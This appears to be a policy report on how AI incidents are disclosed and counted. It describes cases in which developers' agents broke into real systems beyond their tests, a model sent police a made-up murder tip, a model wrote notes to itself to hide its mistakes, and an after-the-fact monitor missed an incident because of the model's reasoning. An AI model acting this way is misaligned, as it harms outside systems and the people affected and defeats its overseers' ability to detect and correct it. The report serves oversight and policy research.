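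The companies have published some of their own tests. Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had released malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the biased reasoning behind such actions had already been declining across Anthropic's models, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors caught them reliably. Its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from the model's written reasoning that the systems under attack weren't real.

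OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. It had left these safeguards out to measure the models' full abilities. One of the most useful lessons for OpenAI was therefore to apply safeguards it already had.

Both companies also paused work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had paused some of its work. A pause delays a developer's work and costs it money, so it is a more convincing sign of commitment than a promise to monitor better, but outsiders can't easily check how much work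 stopped.

### What candour cost

Criticism followed each disclosure. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement had led to new calls for curbs on the technology. When OpenAI published its fuller account in August, Axios's headline focused on the warning signs from May. OpenAI had disclosed that damaging detail itself, and a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to leave such a detail out.

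Anthropic's October disclosure brought a complaint from Philadelphia's police department. In July, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model sent the department a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The department learned of this from Anthropic 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

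Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applied the word to the model's behaviour instead. The difference matters to other developers because a company can avoid criticism for delay by looking for incidents sooner. Still, the police would probably never have known about the tip if Anthropic had kept quiet, so silence would have done the company less harm in the short term.

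Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The false tip came before the changes Anthropic announced in August, so it isn't evidence that those changes failed. But Anthropic evidently did not yet trust the changes enough to keep live access on.

The legal scrutiny is harder to attribute to the disclosures. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of that law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but Anthropic said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The investigation began in the summer, which is consistent with the disclosures having prompted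 it but doesn't prove that they did.

In October the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure, which would put pressure on developers to publish quickly. Anthropic's experience shows a risk in doing so. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

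Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic changed its explanation of why the models had acted, but never its account of which models were involved. A rule could therefore require developers to disclose the basic facts immediately and let them explain the causes later.

Disclosing an incident can also make a company's technology look impressive. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their models were too dangerous to release widely, which critics dismissed as marketing. Risky Bulletin, a cybersecurity newsletter, said the summer's incidents seemed to prove the companies right. A commentary published by ThePrint, an Indian news site, said the models' claimed hacking powers had given technology companies "a shimmer of dangerous glamour". A breach may impress investors or customers who want the most capable model, even if it frightens the public.

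### Why California's law didn't require a report

California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its requirement to report critical safety incidents apparently did not apply. Three of the law's four criteria require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and no account of the breach mentions any of these.

The remaining criterion, deception of the developer, is harder to apply. OpenAI's agents bypassed its controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI, since bypassing controls isn't the same as misleading the people who built them. A lawyer could also dispute whether an attempt to cheat on a test shows a higher risk of catastrophe, as the criterion requires. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception might not have covered this test, which was designed to elicit hacking.

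Lemieux and Abouzeid tentatively conclude that the law covers almost none of the incidents they studied, but they leave the question to a proper legal analysis. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, but it appears not to have been required to report it to California.

Even if the law had applied, it would have required OpenAI to report only to the state, in confidence, so Anthropic would have had no public announcement to act on.

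### What silence means

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models broke into real systems. It is harder to tell which large developers have disclosed nothing. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected 18 incidents that had an accessible first-hand source by the end of September. Every incident in the collection that began in a named company's own training, testing or internal use came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and xAI are not among those companies, but neither is Meta, which did make a disclosure, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it disclosed nothing.

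A developer's silence does not show that its agents have behaved well. By July 20, 2026, all four break-ins by Anthropic's models had already happened, but the company had said nothing about them and could truthfully have said it knew of none. The economists' argument that silence counts as bad news doesn't apply here, because it requires outsiders to know that the silent company has looked for incidents.

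A developer that searched and found nothing could publish that result, along with its method and the number of transcripts it searched. Without these details, a customer who compares Anthropic's four intrusions with zero at another company is partly comparing how hard the two companies looked.

### Why the companies disclosed

OpenAI probably had little choice about its first disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect somebody to trace the agents back to it. When discovery is that likely, even a purely self-interested company will usually do better by disclosing. The July announcement therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a breach that nobody else had noticed.

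OpenAI's later reports are better evidence of openness. On September 16, the company published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Some described events during training that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In one, a model had written instructions to itself to conceal its mistakes, and OpenAI's monitor, which covered only 20% of samples, detected this six weeks later. But journalists and volunteers were already finding traces of OpenAI's agents when the reports were published, so the company also had a reason to appear open.

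Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, since the organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. It disclosed its incidents, but presented them favourably. Its July post listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. In September, after rerunning that model from various points in the same transcript, Anthropic reported that the stop may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. A company concerned only with its image would not have published that result, though Anthropic knew by then that METR would also be reading the transcripts.

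The main evidence that the companies learned from disclosure is what Anthropic did after July 21. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, within two days, for a kind of failure it had missed for months. Anthropic also used the details OpenAI published to build new tests for its own models. Both steps made hidden failures easier to find, even if Anthropic partly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

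A confidential warning from OpenAI to other developers might have prompted the same search. OpenAI did privately tell the maker of the software its agents had exploited about the flaw, so that the maker could fix it. Hugging Face, however, did not know in July which company to ask. A private warning between companies would also not have reached the journalists, volunteers and independent laboratories who saw the public announcements and went on to find activity that the developers had not reported.

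## What AI incident databases can compare, and how their rules could change

Public databases can show that a kind of AI failure happens, but not yet which developer's models fail most often. The number of incidents recorded for a model depends on how often it fails, how much people use it, and how carefully anyone looks for failures.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose developer A's agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff detect half of them. Developer B's agents cause 2,000, but its staff detect only a tenth. If both companies report everything they detect, A reports 500 incidents and B reports 200, so B looks more than twice as safe even though its agents caused twice as many incidents.

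Dividing by exposure doesn't solve this. The table gives B two possible workloads, one smaller than A's and one larger.

| | Developer A | Developer B, small workload | Developer B, large workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the year | 100 million | 50 million | 400 million |
| True incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported incidents | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
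| True incidents per million tasks | 10 | 40 | 5 |

With the small workload, B's agents fail four times as often as A's but still have a slightly lower reported rate. With the large one, B's agents really are safer per task, but they look ten times safer when they are only twice as safe. In general:

**recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × detection rate × share of detected incidents that reach the record**

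A count can rise because any one of these four has risen.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a count based on news reports, because companies testing them in California must report collisions even if no journalist covers them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those company reports with the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for news that arrived up to six months late changed the correlation little.

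The database may be better at tracking serious crashes, since California's count includes minor bumps that newspapers wouldn't cover. But Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million autonomous miles gradually fell. That decline could be due to chance, but the incident count alone would not have shown it.

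When use grows quickly, total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, studied conversations in which Americans turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, to see how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
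| Individual cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad responses rose by about two-thirds and that a user who raised the subject became much less likely to get one. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for error, the researchers estimate a 59% chance that the rate of bad responses fell while use grew, and a 10% chance that it rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify. They think surveys and company data are better than incident reports for measuring such private harms.

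### How an incident gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter an incident database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise that a model caused it rather than a strict bank manager. Someone has to make a record that survives, and it has to reach a person who will report it. The database's editors or software then have to find the report, and the event has to fit their definition of an incident. If no rejected applicant can afford to sue and no journalist investigates, the bank may replace the model before anyone outside identifies the pattern.

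An event must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply. An event with a 50% chance at each filter has a 1.6% chance of entering. An event with a 90% chance at each, as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media might have, has a 53% chance. If both kinds of event were equally common, the second would appear in the database about 34 times as often as the first.

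The method of collection also affects the count. When the researchers looked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The monitor's software groups news stories within a four-day window, so an accident and the resulting lawsuit months later can be counted as two incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. Most of the AI Incident Database's contributors send in stories they come across, and its editors sometimes put many cases in one entry. In the chatbot study, 12 of its entries for 2025 together covered somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 cases, mainly because two described broad patterns.

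Social media posts can reveal some failures that journalists miss. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a model seemed to pursue a goal its user didn't want, hide what it was doing, or both. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people were also using agents more, which could have produced more incidents without any agent becoming less reliable. Posts on X also overrepresent programmers and people already worried about AI.

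AI incident databases give engineers examples to learn from and, once duplicates are removed, a minimum count of how often a harm has happened. They can't support a ranking of developers, but they can support comparisons over time if the same bias affects both periods equally. A surge of media interest in one period would break that assumption.

### Matching incidents to company filings

Researchers can test what companies disclose by comparing an incident database with a second source. In the study described earlier, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with financial filings and found that the filings left out the relevant type of risk for half of 1,901 incidents and for almost all harms to society. They combined the three public databases and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies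 that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved.

Two language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. A person checked samples and mostly agreed with the models' choices. Only 2,230 incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and for 1,901 of those, the company had filings from both before and after the incident.

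The test was easy to pass, because a vague sentence about AI errors could count as disclosure of a particular failure. Even when a warning about any AI harm counted, 26% of the incidents remained undisclosed.

Disclosure has improved for the failures that worry investors. Companies left out the relevant risk for 61% of system failures between 2016 and 2019, but for only 19% between 2024 and 2026. For harms to society, such as disinformation, they left it out in 99% of cases before 2024 and 96% since.

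Companies rarely changed their filings after an incident. When they hadn't already disclosed the type of risk involved, they added it afterwards in 9% of cases. Companies also reported very few of the incidents, so someone trying to verify a database could learn from the filings which risks a company worries about, but could seldom find out what happened in a particular incident.

The study inherits the databases' bias towards newsworthy events. It also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a planned stock-market listing in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article, so future studies may be able to include it.

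### What hospitals had that AI databases lack

New York could compare its heart hospitals because it had several things AI databases still lack. The last column of the table lists what a regulator or an industry body could build.

| | Hospital report cards | AI incident databases now | What someone could build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common outcome | Death in hospital or within 30 days | Different definitions, covering everything from deaths to controversies | A few narrow outcomes, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission |
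| Number of cases | Every operation | Unknown | Counts of tasks, sorted by type of work |
| Risk adjustment | A formula based on age, illness and so on | None | A formula based on the agent's permissions, tools and type of work |
| Similar providers | About 30 heart hospitals in one state | A few large developers with different, fast-changing products | Comparisons between customers that use agents for the same job, or between versions of one product |
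| Outside records | Medicare bills, patients' charts | Mostly news stories | Customers' logs and reports from the owners of affected systems |

The easiest part of making incidents comparable is probably defining a common outcome. An investigator can check a log to see whether "an agent used a password that nobody had given it", whereas "an agent deceived its developer" requires a judgement about a model's intentions. Narrow outcomes would leave out biased decisions and many other harms, so a database would need several of them, and developers might neglect any harms it didn't count.

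If developers reported how many tasks their agents perform and counted the same outcome, risk adjustment could work much as it does for surgeons. Suppose that across the industry, agents take 20 unauthorised actions per million tasks when they can change a customer's files, and one per million when they can only read them. Developer C's agents perform 10 million tasks with permission to change files and 90 million with read-only access, so we would expect 200 + 90 = 290 incidents. If they cause 232, that is 20% fewer than expected. Developer D's agents perform 100 million tasks, all with read-only access, and cause 130 incidents, 30% more than the 100 expected. C has the higher raw rate, 2.3 incidents per million tasks against 1.3, but D's agents are less reliable after adjusting for the type of task.

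Developers could cheat by recording read-only tasks as riskier ones, just as a hospital can list extra illnesses for its patients. An auditor could check those records against the permissions customers granted, which are easier to verify than a diagnosis.

The small number of developers is a harder problem. If only one company sells agents to hospital pharmacies, no formula can separate the danger of pharmacy work from the faults of that company's agents. But thousands of businesses use the same agents. Comparing 200 pharmacies that all use one product could show which ways of supervising it work best, though it would not show whether a competitor's product is safer.

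A record of incidents kept independently of developers matters most, because every other improvement depends on what developers detect and report. Hospital bills revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported. For AI, the closest equivalent would be logs collected from customers and from the owners of systems that agents attacked.

### Requiring reports of more events

Several groups have proposed changes to the reporting rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes seven recommendations to governments:

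- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports;
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

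The first two would close the widest gap in the current laws. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) pointed out that, as of late November 2026, no known case of an agent breaking out of its limits had clearly met the threshold that the three state laws share.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, under these laws, a developer has to report only after establishing both deception and increased catastrophic risk. Often nobody can establish either without an investigation, and prompting one is among the main purposes of a report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal a dangerous ability or expose a security failure. This would make it harder for a developer to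 avoid reporting by arguing about what its model intended.

Evidence from data breaches suggests that closing such loopholes matters. Wei and Heim describe research on state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reports. Some companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

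A duty to report near misses would prevent a developer from leaving out a serious failure because luck prevented harm. But companies could game the duty in new ways, such as burying one alarming event among thousands of trivial ones or defining a near miss so narrowly that they have none. The volume could be a problem even if every company is honest, since one estimate cited by Wei and Heim puts near misses in medicine at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing California's law, treats sorting incident information by urgency as one of the state's main early decisions. A regulator could require individual reports of a short list of serious near misses and accept quarterly totals for the rest.

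Publishing each company's number of near misses as a measure of safety would be a mistake. Staff would have a reason to stop reporting them, and companies that found more of them through better monitoring would look less safe.

People other than developers also know about failures. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report whatever they saw. All three channels would use the same classification so that analysts could combine the reports. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

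The CSET proposal protects against gaming mainly through overlapping reporting channels, because a developer that leaves out an incident can't be sure that a customer won't report it. Open channels also attract false and duplicate reports, including from competitors, so officials would need to verify a report before counting it. The European Union's draft guidelines on serious incidents gave users, academics and campaign groups no structured way to report, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*.

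Public reports may be the only source of information about incidents involving models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. If criminals released such a worm, the company that trained the model would have no record of it, and a law aimed at frontier developers would not cover it.

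### Publishing exposure and preserving evidence

If developers published how many tasks their agents perform, readers could better judge whether a company has few incidents because its agents are safe or because they do little work. But developers might then inflate the number. A company with 40 incidents in 10 million difficult tasks has a rate of 4 per million. If it adds 30 million one-line questions to the total, its rate falls to 1 per million. Publishing separate figures for different kinds of work would limit this. Companies may object that usage figures are commercial secrets, but they could publish ranges, such as 10 to 20 million tasks, and give exact figures to the regulator.

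Published exposure is useful only if someone can reconstruct what happened during those tasks. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify whether they must record which tools an agent used, what it wrote to its memory or who delegated the task to it. Six months may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 intrusion, and a developer that kept logs for only the minimum period might have deleted the evidence by then.

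A rule on preserving logs would make it harder for a developer to avoid evidence of failures by keeping no records, but it could also lead companies to log only what the rule lists. Agents might alter their logs, either because an attacker has hijacked them or to hide a failure, so developers would have to store the logs where agents can't change them. Keeping everything would be expensive and could conflict with privacy law, which requires companies to hold as little personal data as they can.

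When an agent attacks someone else's system, as in the Hugging Face breach, a reliable identifier on the agent would let the victim report the incident under the right developer's name. But attackers would remove or forge such identifiers, so a missing identifier wouldn't rule out any developer.

### Investigators, auditors and safe harbours

Developers have so far chosen who investigates their incidents and what the investigators examine. GovAI thinks the voluntary investigations in 2026 produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. CSET wants an independent agency to find the root causes of major incidents, as investigation boards do in transport.

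An independent investigator would make it harder for a company to publish a flattering explanation. Companies could respond by writing less down, or by having lawyers run their internal reviews so they can claim the results are privileged. America's transport investigators avoid some of these problems because they can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim think this lack of regulatory power is one reason companies cooperate with the investigators.

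Others want investigators to have more power. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let a government agency obtain the information it needs and order all relevant AI companies, not only the one that had the incident, to change their safety procedures. That would spread lessons faster than voluntary sharing, but it could discourage honest reporting, since a report could lead to expensive orders for the company that made it. Having one body investigate and another enforce would reduce that deterrent.

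OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, although it isn't clear that the AI Act required this. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Because the office can ask further questions, it may learn more, but a cautious company could conclude that it is safer not to report an incident when the law may not require it.

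A safe harbour would reduce the incentive to conceal what a company already knows, but companies could abuse it by reporting an incident only when a journalist is about to publish it, or by reporting every bad decision to gain immunity. To prevent this, the rule could protect only reports made before anyone else has found the incident, and exclude reckless conduct. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a bond, which a developer would pay in advance and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. Officials would still have to distinguish a developer that found no incidents from one that didn't look.

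It's also unclear how much a safe harbour would help AI companies. The main American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when an agent acts by itself. Prosecution is therefore already unlikely, so protection from it would offer companies little. They probably worry more about lawsuits, so a useful safe harbour would have to limit how plaintiffs can use the reports. That could leave victims without the evidence they need, unless they could still obtain the underlying logs. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible, given how little hospitals trusted a similar protection.

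Audits could address the detection problem that distorts every comparison. Developer B's staff found 200 incidents. If an auditor independently searches B's logs and finds 100, of which only 10 are on B's list, then B seems to have found about a tenth of its incidents, and the true total is probably near 200 ÷ 10% = 2,000. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from every register. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are so conspicuous that both searches find them, because the two lists will overlap too much.

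An auditor could also plant 100 artificial failures in the logs and count how many the developer's monitors catch. Developers might tune their monitors to the planted failures, so auditors would have to keep changing the failures. In either case, a developer should not be able to choose an auditor because it is lenient, so Illinois's rule against tying the auditor's fee to the findings is useful. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Signing it doesn't establish what an auditor will be allowed to see.

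### What to publish, and when

Victims need to know about an incident sooner than the public does. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

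Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, a company should send a brief notice immediately and the details later. This would prevent companies from using an unfinished investigation as a reason for silence. But they might send vague notices and never complete them, so the rule would need a deadline for the full report. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which would cost less and let staff concentrate on fixing the problem. Duplicate requirements also add to the cost. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 agencies. A single form that several agencies accept would save work without reducing what companies report.

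Developers can have good security reasons to delay publication, because other companies may need time to fix the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the AI developers' industry body, therefore stresses getting information to the right people in time. But developers could also cite security to hide embarrassing failures. A fixed delay of 90 days, for example, with an independent official deciding on any extension, would make this harder.

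Anonymizing incident reports is harder in AI than in aviation. A report about a misheard instruction could come from almost any of thousands of pilots, but there are so few large AI developers that readers could often guess which one had trained a model of a certain size in a certain month. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories, each containing several incidents, instead of written narratives. They also warn that someone could work out a competitor's confidential data by submitting carefully designed false reports and comparing them with the published totals. Broad categories protect companies better, but engineers learn less from them, so other developers might need a fuller version than the public gets.

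A database shouldn't rank developers by raw incident count. In the opening example, such a ranking would put developer A below developer B because A's staff looked harder, and A could move up by dismissing half of those staff. Without a ranking, though, a company with a terrible record could always say that the figures aren't comparable, and journalists may produce their own rankings, as they did with California's reports on self-driving cars. The database's editors could at least print the exposure and an auditor's estimate of the detection rate beside each count, and mark either one as missing when a developer won't supply it.
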